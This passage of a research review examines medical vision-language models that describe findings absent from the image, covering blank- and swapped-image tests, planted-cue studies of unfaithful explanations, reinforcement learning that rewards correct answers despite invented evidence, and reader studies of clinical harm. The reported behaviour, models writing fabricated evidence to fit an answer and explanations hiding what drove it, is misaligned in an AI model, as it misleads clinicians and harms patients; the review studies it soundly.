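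Felizzi and colleagues found cases in which a model chose the same option with the real and the blank image but supported it with contradictory visual descriptions. At least one description in each pair must be invented, and the unchanged answer suggests that neither decided it. We would expect this pattern from a model that chooses an answer from the text and then writes evidence to fit. Felizzi and colleagues do not count these cases, so their work does not show whether the pattern is common.

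In one example from Felizzi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed a complete heart block from the written case, then described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, although the ECG was blank. In another, GPT-4o correctly identified a harmless skin growth without seeing the photographs and cited "comedo-like openings" and "pseudo-horn cysts", two textbook signs visible under magnification. They class this answer as sound inference from the text. But the case details they list, such as the patient's age and the growth's size and colour, include neither sign, so GPT-4o may have inferred both from the diagnosis.

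High accuracy with blank images can also have innocent explanations. A good doctor can often guess the diagnosis from the history alone, and the questions may have been in the models' training data. Felizzi and colleagues did not check whether they were.

### Whether an explanation discloses a planted hint

Removing the image reveals invented findings, but it can't show what influences an answer when the image is there. Moll and colleagues tested this by planting cues in chest X-ray questions. Proprietary models scored far higher than open ones on attribution but only slightly higher on fidelity. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did.

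An automatic evaluator produced these scores. Moll and colleagues compared it with four radiologists using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau-b was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for clinical fidelity and 0.091 for whether the tone matched the model's confidence. Without ties, 0.670 would mean that two raters agreed on the order of about 83% of pairs, and 0.387 about 69%. The radiologists disagreed with each other to a similar extent. The large gap in attribution is therefore better supported than the small gap in fidelity.

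Even when a model's explanation acknowledged a hint, the rest of it did not always match the X-ray. For example, a model can state that the question suggested pneumonia and still describe consolidation in a clear lung.

Training on explanations written from known answers could plausibly make a model poor at disclosing what influenced its answers. In VITAL and MedChain, the teachers were given the target's location and strictly instructed not to mention it, so every training explanation omitted one of its sources. But human-written reports also rarely mention what prompted a conclusion, and Moll and colleagues did not compare models by how their training explanations were written.

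### Newer models

There are signs that newer models invent missing inputs less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from the second half of 2026, reports that they are even less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs".

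Neither result is specific to images. A model may detect a missing spreadsheet and still describe a missing X-ray, particularly if the software around it indicates that a file is attached. Detecting that an image is absent is also easier than detecting that a real image lacks a particular sign. Ahmed and colleagues found this kind of gap when they trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decline questions with unsuitable images. Its mirage rate, averaged over four training runs, fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray.

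### What could cause it

Replies to MIRAGE have disagreed more about whether its results are new than about the results themselves. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, endorsed the study and linked it to earlier work by Anh Totti Nguyen on the weak vision of such models. The blog commentary attributes the behaviour to language shortcuts that researchers had documented in visual question answering since 2016, long before models trained on one another's reasoning traces.

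Ahmed and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. Consider the best possible model that ignores the image and the best possible model that uses it. Their average losses differ by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If "yes" is correct for 90% of questions of some type, the uncertainty before seeing the image is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. Perfect use of the image can't lower the loss by more than that, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training therefore gives the model little reason to use the image when the wording already predicts the answer. It gives no reason at all to object to a missing image, because ordinary training sets contain no such examples.

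Their experiments support this account. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 questions with the right images and short correct answers raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 96.4%. The answers were typically about three tokens long and contained no reasoning traces, so such traces can't explain the rise. Much of it may come from the short format, which leaves little room to object, since instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with replies that declined to answer, lowered the rate to 6.1%, but the model then also failed to answer 22.2% of questions with the right image, up from 1.6%.

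The same behaviour may have more than one internal cause. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an open model's reply mirage-like if removing the image left the answer the same and barely changed the wording. They then rephrased questions until they had pairs about the same image in which one reply was mirage-like and the other was not. A simple classifier could usually identify the mirage-like reply from the difference between the model's internal activations for the two replies. For the small model Ovis2.5-2B, it was right for 97.4% of VQA-RAD pairs and 71.0% of MedXpertQA pairs.

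Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages come directly from the wording of the question, while in others the model forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. The visual description would be an unused finding in the first case and an invented finding that affects the answer in the second. They leave the causal test to future work. Their labels are also only a proxy, because a model that reads an image correctly can give the same answer it would have guessed.

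These results don't rule out a contribution from answer-conditioned traces. If teacher models mention air bronchograms in nearly every pneumonia case, the mention depends less on the particular X-ray, and training on it does even less to make the student model use the image. But commercial developers' disclosures are too general to show whether their models were trained on such traces. For example, Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Fable 5.1, which could include answer-conditioned traces, answer-blind ones, or neither.

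The Stanford researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential and recommend controlled training experiments. To isolate the effect of writing explanations from known answers, researchers could repeat Lee, Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment with medical images and ask both student models about scans they were not shown. Comparing the students' results on real, blank and shuffled images, as Zafar, Murali and Vashist do in *Beyond Accuracy* for models trained by reinforcement learning, would also show whether either student had stopped using the image. Tests without images are more informative when the reasoning traces used in training are known, as with CheXthought, a collection of radiologists' own reasoning.

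## Rewarding correct answers: higher accuracy, less use of the image

Developers can also train a medical model to reason without giving it example explanations. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning traces, and a program rewards those that end in the correct answer. No teacher is involved, so none of these traces are answer-conditioned. Answer-conditioning therefore cannot explain any drop in image use that this training causes.

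Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, trained several open models this way. For each question, the model wrote eight traces. A trace earned a reward of +1 if it had the required format and ended in the correct answer, and −1 otherwise. The training method compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight traces are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct traces more probable and the wrong ones less so. A trace that describes a nonexistent nodule and reaches the right option by chance gets the same advantage as one that describes a real nodule and chooses the right option, a weakness that STaR's filter shared.

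### Real, blank and swapped images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues tested two of the MedVLThinker models alongside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model from which both started. One had trained on medical questions in text alone, and the other on questions about figures from medical papers. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each question three times: with the real image, with a plain grey one, and with another image drawn at random from the same benchmark. They call this last condition "shuffled" and define four measures:

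- Visual reliance is accuracy with real images minus accuracy with shuffled images.
- Blank drop is accuracy with real images minus accuracy with blank images.
- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the image is shuffled, whether or not they are correct.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of replies that make a visual claim and keep the same answer when the image is shuffled.

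On VQA-RAD, for example, the image-trained model scored 63% with real images, 44% with blank ones and 46% with shuffled ones. Its visual reliance was therefore 17 points and its blank drop 19 points. Shuffling changed 29 of its 100 answers, an image sensitivity of 29%.

For the fourth measure, a program searches for observational words such as "visible" or "irregular" in text that does not repeat the question. Across the benchmarks, the image-trained model made visual claims in 70% of its replies. Its hallucinated visual reasoning rate was 43%, meaning that 43% of all its replies made visual claims and the answer stayed the same when the image was swapped. Among only the replies with visual claims, the answer stayed the same in about 61%, compared with about 55% for the base model and 53% for the text-trained model.

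The table gives accuracy with real images, followed by image sensitivity, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA (pathology) | 62 / 42 | 56 / 46 | 60 / 32 |
| PMC-VQA (figures from papers) | 50 / 63 | 44 / 65 | 57 / 55 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 60 / 45 | 62 / 47 | 55 / 43 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 54 / 43 | 63 / 42 | 63 / 29 |
| All four | 56.5 / 48.2 | 56.2 / 50.0 | 58.8 / 39.8 |

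The image-trained model had the highest accuracy and the lowest image sensitivity. Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but made the models depend less on the image. The text-trained model kept its sensitivity, but on PathVQA it scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. That difference was not statistically significant.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* highlights a case in which a chest X-ray replaced an abdominal CT scan and the models were asked whether the liver was normal. The text-trained model noted that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. Although the image-trained model had the lowest sensitivity overall, it correctly declined to give a definite answer in this case.

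### What an unchanged answer means

A swapped image can have the same correct answer as the original. If the correct answer is "yes" for half the images in a yes-or-no benchmark, a perfect reader would change its answer on only about half of the random swaps. The claim by Zafar and colleagues that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers "ignore image content entirely" is therefore too strong.

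In a larger test, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions from three benchmarks to seven models for *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*. When a random image replaced the real one, 61.9% of answers stayed the same, but much of this agreement could be coincidence. The models answered "yes" to 48.7% of questions with the real image and 29.4% with a random one. Unrelated answers given at those rates would agree about 0.487 × 0.294 + 0.513 × 0.706 = 51% of the time, about 11 points less than the observed agreement. The models were also slightly more confident with the random images (90.1%) than with the real ones (87.1%), so their confidence did not indicate the mismatch.

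In *Beyond Accuracy*, about half of the drop in image sensitivity came from fewer switches between wrong answers, which is hardly a loss of visual skill. The share of answers that changed from one wrong answer to another when the image was shuffled fell from 7.4% for the base model to 3.3% for the image-trained model. The share that were right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one fell from 26.8% to 23.2%, and the share that went the other way fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

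On VQA-RAD, visual reliance rose from 9 to 17 points while image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues take this as evidence that visual reliance alone can mislead. But if all 100 questions were yes-or-no, the figures imply that the real image helped the base model on 26 questions and hurt it on 17, while it helped the image-trained model on 23 and hurt it on 6. Most of the drop in sensitivity would then come from the real image causing fewer wrong answers.

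There is also some doubt about what the shuffled images were. Four months later, most of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026). It reports the same shuffled accuracies for the same three models but describes the images as the originals cut into patches and rearranged. A model could reasonably give the same answer to a rearranged pathology slide, because the slide keeps its colours and textures, whereas a slide from another patient may show something different.

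Even a clean image swap can't show that a model didn't use a particular finding. Suppose it reports fluid at the base of one lung, then reports a mass on the swapped X-ray, and calls both scans abnormal. The answer is the same, but the model may have based it on a different finding each time. A finding can also be true even if the model didn't use it, and *Beyond Accuracy* gives no figures for how many of the claims were false. The researchers describe a manual audit of 50 wrong answers per model but do not report its results.

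A stricter test is to edit the image so that the correct answer changes, as Xiong and colleagues did with chest X-rays. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, X-rays and brain scans. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. Nine commercial models recognized 82.9% to 88.8% of the original lesions and still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased ones. None reported a lesion on a blank image. Erasing can leave signs of a lesion, but the models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time on 20 erasures that specialists had accepted.

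These results are much stronger evidence that a model's answer can stay the same when the visual evidence for it is removed. But Gurram and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, and they did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They also found that a model can pass this test without getting better at reading ordinary images. A small model that they trained on edited images reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present, but did no better than its base model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames from the same patients.

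### The gain in accuracy

The accuracy gain in *Beyond Accuracy* is less certain than the fall in image sensitivity. The image-trained model answered nine more questions correctly than the base model out of 400, and according to the follow-up, neither trained model's accuracy differed significantly from the base model's. Image sensitivity fell by 34 answers out of 400. Assuming the two models' answers are independent, that drop is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

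The gain disappears on the full test sets. On VQA-RAD, Huang and colleagues report 68.8% accuracy for the base model and 63.5% for the image-trained model, which had been nine points ahead on the sample of 100 questions. The base model averaged 62.3% over the same four benchmarks, the text-trained model 62.0% and the image-trained model 60.6%. The image-trained model's clearest gain, from 49.3% to 55.4%, was on PMC-VQA, the source of its training questions. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) also found a MedVLThinker model slightly less accurate than its base, at 53.6% against 56.5% over six benchmarks.

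The follow-up also tested the models on prompts with no image. The base model scored 34.5%, the text-trained model 47.0% and the image-trained model 54.8%, only four points below its score with real images. Some of this rise may come from the trained models answering more often, since a reply that declines because the image is missing earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes earns +1.

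### Where the visual language comes from

Zafar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to produce visual language without using the image, and that the vocabulary "likely comes from supervised fine-tuning". They did not test this. If they mean fine-tuning on medical reasoning traces, the suggestion is a poor fit for the two models they studied, because Huang and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the general-purpose Qwen model. Qwen already made visual claims in 68% of its replies, compared with 74% and 70% for the trained models, so most of this behavior was present before the medical training. It could still come from Qwen's earlier fine-tuning.

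A direct test of what learning from a teacher's traces adds would be fairly easy, because Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on traces written by GPT-4o for the image questions and by DeepSeek-R1 for the text questions. The test would measure how often those fine-tuned models make visual claims and how often their answers stay the same when the image changes.

### When the reward requires looking

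Experiments outside medicine separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the questions. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on geometry problems. Training with the real diagrams raised its accuracy by 23.8 points from 17.5%. Training with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram still raised its accuracy by 12.5 points when it was tested with real diagrams. For a seven-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose after training with blank or mismatched images, in some cases by more than with the correct images.

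Much of what a model learns from the reward therefore doesn't depend on seeing the image. But the resulting model doesn't necessarily ignore images. When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, none of their smaller models gained more than five points over the base model, so the skills learned from grey rectangles helped mostly on problems with a diagram.

Longer training somewhat reduced visual skill. Ye and colleagues measured this skill with pairs of plots that share a question but have different correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero. This method therefore avoids the main problem with random swaps. After 400 training steps with real diagrams, accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44% in two runs, while the share of correct pairs fell from 45.5% to about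 41%.

The researchers then kept the same kind of reward but changed the questions. In one example, the model had to find the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which can't be worked out from the text. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on new and more crowded plots, and training on grey rectangles produced almost none of the early gain. Adding a caption that contained the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds. Rewarding correct answers can therefore strengthen a model's use of images if the questions require it, which is a reason to choose medical training questions that need the image.

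The follow-up to *Beyond Accuracy* changed the reward instead, giving the model a bonus for changing its answer when a similar image with a different correct answer replaced the original. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, although the training and test questions came from overlapping benchmarks. But the new model did worse on the measure that first suggested a problem. When the image was shuffled, 69.8% of its answers stayed the same, compared with 51.8% for the base model.

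### Weak perception as a rival explanation

A model may also invent findings because it reads the image badly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, argue that a model reasoning step by step must first put what it sees into words, and that any mistake in that description affects the rest of its reasoning. They compared step-by-step reasoning with one-word or short-phrase answers for seven models on five medical benchmarks. Direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Reasoning lowered a model's average accuracy by between 1.4 points (Grok-4-Fast) and 14.3 points (Hulu-Med, a medical model).

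To test whether perception was the problem, they gave four models two kinds of help on SLAKE: a box marking the relevant region and a description of the image written by what they call an expert-level model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct, no help | Step by step, no help | Step by step, description | Direct, box and description | Step by step, box and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
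| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

The box alone raised step-by-step accuracy by about 7 points for InternVL3 and Lingshu and 9 for Hulu-Med. The box and description together closed the gap between the two ways of answering for three of the models and narrowed it from 24 points to 11 for Hulu-Med.

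The box is better evidence of weak perception than the description, because it only shows the model where to look, while a description can contain the answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues also found that wrong boxes and descriptions severely reduced step-by-step accuracy, which they read as proof that reasoning depends on accurate perception. The result could equally show that the models follow whatever text they are given, as Bhowal and colleagues observed when altered findings changed answers about a plain grey picture.

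Blurring or removing the image reduced accuracy more when models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. At least in these models, writing out the evidence seems to go with greater dependence on the image. Weak perception is therefore a good explanation for invented findings that lead to wrong answers, but a weaker one for cases where a model cites a finding and then gives an answer that doesn't depend on it.

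Vision-language models sometimes fail to use information that their image encoders have captured. Jeddi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image encoder, and it identified types of blood cell with 96.2% accuracy. The full model, asked to choose the type from a list, was right 13.2% of the time. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the figures were 92.5% and 50.5%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same collection, but the encoder's output must have contained the information it relied on. On other tasks the encoder itself was poor. For retinal photographs, the classifier reached only 44.0%, compared with 57.8% for a specialized image model.

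Supervised fine-tuning on medical data raised the full model's accuracy on blood cells to 76.0% without changing the classifier's score. A different model trained by reinforcement learning scored 14.0%. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, so it helps little when the model can't yet connect what the encoder detects to the right words. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model that connection, but a teacher's invented findings would also enter the training data at this stage.

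## What invented findings can do in clinical use

An invented finding harms a patient only if it changes what a doctor does. In published examples, invented findings appear alongside wrong diagnoses, and in experiments, wrong advice from a computer has changed doctors' decisions. There is much less evidence of injury to real patients.

### Wrong diagnoses with invented evidence

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedSynapse-V*, compared their own model with Med-R1 and MMedExpert-R1, two medical models trained by reinforcement learning. One case was a chest X-ray with an obvious pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which usually blunts the sharp corners where the ribs meet the diaphragm. Med-R1 reported that the corners were sharp, described nonexistent abnormal markings in both lungs, and missed the fluid. MMedExpert-R1 invented a cavity and diagnosed a lung abscess.

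On a pathology slide, Med-R1 described intact tissue boundaries and diagnosed fibroadenoma, a benign breast lump. On the same slide, MMedExpert-R1 described cancer cells invading vessels and diagnosed an invasive breast cancer. Both were wrong. The first error could lead a doctor to reassure the patient, and the second could lead to cancer treatment.

The third case was a head CT with an unusually bright area, which often means fresh bleeding. Med-R1 reported that there was none and diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery. If the patient was bleeding, the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors use for some blocked arteries could make the bleeding worse. MMedExpert-R1 described a bright ring around dead tissue and diagnosed an abscess. It invented the same ring and dead centre on a brain MRI that showed a meningioma, a usually benign tumour. The repetition suggests that the model uses a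 stock description, though two cases are too few to tell.

Zhu and colleagues chose these cases to show the advantages of their own model, which diagnosed all of them correctly. Across seven benchmarks it averaged only 59.6%, compared with 55.7% for MMedExpert-R1, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such errors occur. Their model also answers briefly without writing a reasoning trace, so an invented finding is unlikely to appear in its output even when it misreads a scan.

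Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Gap in Ophthalmic AI* that their own model, OphthaReason, misread a retinal image. It missed hard exudates, which are yellowish deposits from leaking blood vessels. It reported cotton wool spots, pale patches that suggest a poor blood supply, where there were none. They note that these errors could make diabetic eye disease look less severe, exaggerate the loss of blood supply, and lead to referrals with the wrong urgency.

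It is unclear whether the invented findings caused these wrong diagnoses. When Wu, Yao and colleagues inserted false statements into OphthaReason's reasoning, its diagnosis changed in 69.89% of cases, so an invented finding could well cause a wrong diagnosis. But a model that is already likely to diagnose an abscess could also invent a cavity that fits that diagnosis. Either way, the clinician reads a wrong diagnosis with apparent evidence for it.

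### Needless tests, missed disease and false records

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a test of five models on chest X-rays from an emergency department. One model, MedVersa, reported a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that was not there. Another, Lingshu, missed a large pneumothorax on a different X-ray. Doctors sometimes treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so the false finding could lead to an unnecessary procedure, and the missed one could delay a procedure the patient needs.

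Many invented findings would probably matter less. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports and asked four radiologists to find them and judge their importance. Every planted error was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. Across errors of all kinds, they considered 35% significant in chest reports and 24% in abdominal reports. These shares could differ for errors that models make themselves. When models describe scans they were never shown, for example, their invented findings lean towards serious disease.

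A false normal detail may be more dangerous than a false alarm, because a further scan can correct the alarm, but a reassuring report gives the doctor less reason to order one. Invented findings can also be falsely reassuring. In another of Zhu and colleagues' cases, MMedExpert-R1 described layered calcium in a lung nodule, a typical sign of a harmless one, and wrongly diagnosed a benign granuloma. Models can also simply miss disease. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of leading general-purpose models, found that their perceptual errors were often failures to detect an abnormality.

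An invented statement can also remain in the patient's record. In the emergency X-ray test, MedVersa added a false statement about communication with a physician. A doctor who reads this later may assume that someone has already passed on an urgent result.

*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) measured how often invented content appears in a simpler, text-only task. A language model rearranged existing radiology reports into templates, and medical residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). At those rates, 10,000 to 15,000 of every million reports processed would contain invented content. All 11 were among the 30% of reports with the lowest text-similarity scores, so a program could direct reviewers to the reports most likely to contain errors. A model that writes a report directly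 from a scan has no original text to compare it with.

### Radiologists given wrong results

Doctors can prevent all of these harms by checking the image and rejecting the false finding. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably radiologists do this. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT for possible lung cancer. In three sessions they also saw results they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen these results themselves, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight cancer-free X-rays "abnormal". They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story.

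The table gives the estimated error rates on those 12 X-rays, in percent. A missed cancer means that the radiologist recommended no follow-up.

| Condition | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-up when AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0 | 86.0 |
| AI result deleted | 26.7 | 80.5 |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7 | 80.5 |

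The increases are large, but the figures for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per condition. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% figure is 21.5% to 46.9%.

Radiologists followed an AI's wrong "abnormal" results slightly more often when they believed its output would be kept on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when any disagreement is on record. Keeping the AI's findings might help others trace an error later, but if this explanation is right, it could also make radiologists less willing to correct the error.

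The box appeared only on X-rays that the AI labelled abnormal, so it can't have pointed radiologists to the four cancers that the AI labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, which left them more attention for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. The box made no statistically significant difference on the cancer-free X-rays, where it marked a nonexistent lesion.

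Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found a similar effect among radiologists and among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight cases, with accurate advice on some and inaccurate advice on others. Inaccurate advice affected performance on every case to some degree. The gap in performance between accurate and inaccurate advice was large on two cases with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss it. Wrong advice may therefore be especially harmful in cases where doctors most need a second look.

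### When the advice comes with a written explanation

Medical vision-language models also give reasons for their advice, which could help a doctor notice a mistake or could make the mistake more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared these effects in 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The researchers selected the cases so that the suggestion was correct 70% of the time.

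Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a saliency map and 20 with both. A saliency map colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the model's prediction. The model wrote the explanations from the image and its own predicted finding. This resembles writing an answer-conditioned trace, except that the answer came from the model and could be wrong.

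When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both a written explanation and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. The written explanations also made the model seem better than it was. Participants rated the model with saliency maps as 17% less accurate on average than the one with written explanations, although both were equally accurate.

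Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation scored in the upper half for correctness, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. A doctor who finds the stated evidence on the X-ray can therefore still be misled, because true observations can support a wrong diagnosis.

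False observations in the text also did little to discourage participants from accepting the suggestion. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map, because they were more willing to accept the suggestion. That is a success if only the diagnosis matters. But a doctor who accepts the right diagnosis without objecting to the false evidence might also copy that evidence into the patient's record.

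Kayser and colleagues tested explanations of varying quality and did not isolate the effect of invented findings. They also found no significant difference between the four conditions when they averaged over right and wrong suggestions. The participants worked online, without clinical responsibilities. A direct test would show doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without one invented finding. Wu, Yao and colleagues also call for studies of how faithful and unfaithful reasoning affect clinicians' decisions.

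### Why AI can still help on average

AI advice can mislead doctors when it is wrong and still improve their accuracy overall, because it is usually right. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 24 physicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI system that detects abnormalities. With its help, the share of abnormalities they missed fell from 24.3% to 14.4%, and they raised fewer false alarms. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, likewise found a benefit for doctors who were not radiologists, but tested only correct advice.

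The balance depends partly on how good the doctor is without help. Bernstein and colleagues cite a figure of 87% for the share of chest X-ray abnormalities that AI systems detect, which means that they miss 13 in 100. Suppose a radiologist misses 2.7% of abnormalities when working alone but 33.0% of those that the AI wrongly calls normal, as in the first two rows of the table. The AI's errors then add

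13 × (0.330 − 0.027) = 3.9

missed abnormalities per 100. Even if the AI prevented every miss among the other 87, it would save only 87 × 0.027 = 2.3. A physician who misses 24.3% alone would miss about 21 of those 87, so the same AI could help that physician a great deal. These figures come from different studies and a handful of selected X-rays, so they illustrate the trade-off without predicting its size.

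Doctors also don't always follow the AI's advice. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulation with CT scans of lung nodules, radiologists changed their follow-up recommendation in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's results. Seven of the changes turned a wrong recommendation into a correct one, and one did the reverse.

Wu, Yao and colleagues ran one of the few such tests of a model that writes out its reasoning, OphthaReason. Two junior clinicians diagnosed 150 difficult eye cases with 56.00% accuracy alone and 64.67% with the model's help. The model alone scored 59.33%. Senior specialists also judged the clinicians' reasoning to be more correct with the model's help. But the published results don't separate out the cases where OphthaReason was wrong, so it is unclear whether its invented findings misled anyone.

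### What users report

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed people who work in medicine and medical research between September and December 2024, and 70 of the 75 participants completed the survey. Thirty-seven respondents had encountered hallucinations, most often in literature reviews (38 mentions), but also in diagnosis (15) and treatment recommendations (13). Of the 59 who rated the impact, 7 called it high or very high, and 31 called it low or reported none. Fifty-one said they checked outputs against other sources, and 11 said they ignored erroneous outputs.

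We can't estimate from the survey how often invented findings affect patients. Only 23 of the participants were physicians, and the tools they named were mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users also notice only some errors, so a doctor who accepted a convincing false finding would not have known to report it.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that a range of models hallucinated less when asked to reason step by step. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning usually made models less accurate on medical image questions. The tasks were very different, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Kim, Jeong and colleagues used Med-HALT, a text-only benchmark that asks models, for example, to recognize a nonsensical medical question, notice that none of the options is correct, or recall a paper's title from its database number. The text of the reasoning questions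 already contains all the details of the case, whereas a model that reads a scan must first detect the evidence.

The benchmark's main score also measures something narrower than hallucination. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25, so if a is the share of correct answers, the average score is

a − 0.25 × (1 − a) = 1.25a − 0.25.

The score therefore depends only on accuracy. A model could raise its score while inventing more facts in its reasoning, much as Jiang and colleagues' student model chose better answers while writing more false steps.

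### Deployed products and regulation

The reader studies show that wrong advice can cause errors in simulated readings, and that a written explanation can make those errors more likely than a saliency map does. None of the studies followed patients to see whether a doctor's wrong decision harmed them. Such harm is plausible, because imaging results feed into decisions about biopsies, cancer staging and treatment, as *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) points out. But that paper doesn't document any patient harmed by an invented finding from a deployed product.

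If a radiologist accepts a lesion that a model invented and signs the report, the error may look like the radiologist's own, so such cases would be hard to identify. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that legal responsibility is difficult to establish when developers, clinicians and hospitals all contributed to a decision. *RadLE* warns that clinicians are adopting general-purpose models without oversight from their institutions. A hospital that doesn't know about a tool can't easily trace errors to it.

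The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses, treats or monitors patients. Its makers must obtain clearance or approval by a route that depends on the risk. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. An imaging model intended for diagnosis is therefore still regulated as a device even if it explains its answers.

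In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions. An explanation that cites findings the system did not use could look like such information without providing it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. As adopted, the Act applies this requirement to medical devices only from August 2027.

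In early 2025, Kim, Jeong and colleagues judged that existing legal frameworks did not adequately address the detection and prevention of hallucinations. Testing diagnostic accuracy alone would not be enough, because software can reliably detect pneumonia and still describe air bronchograms that are not there.

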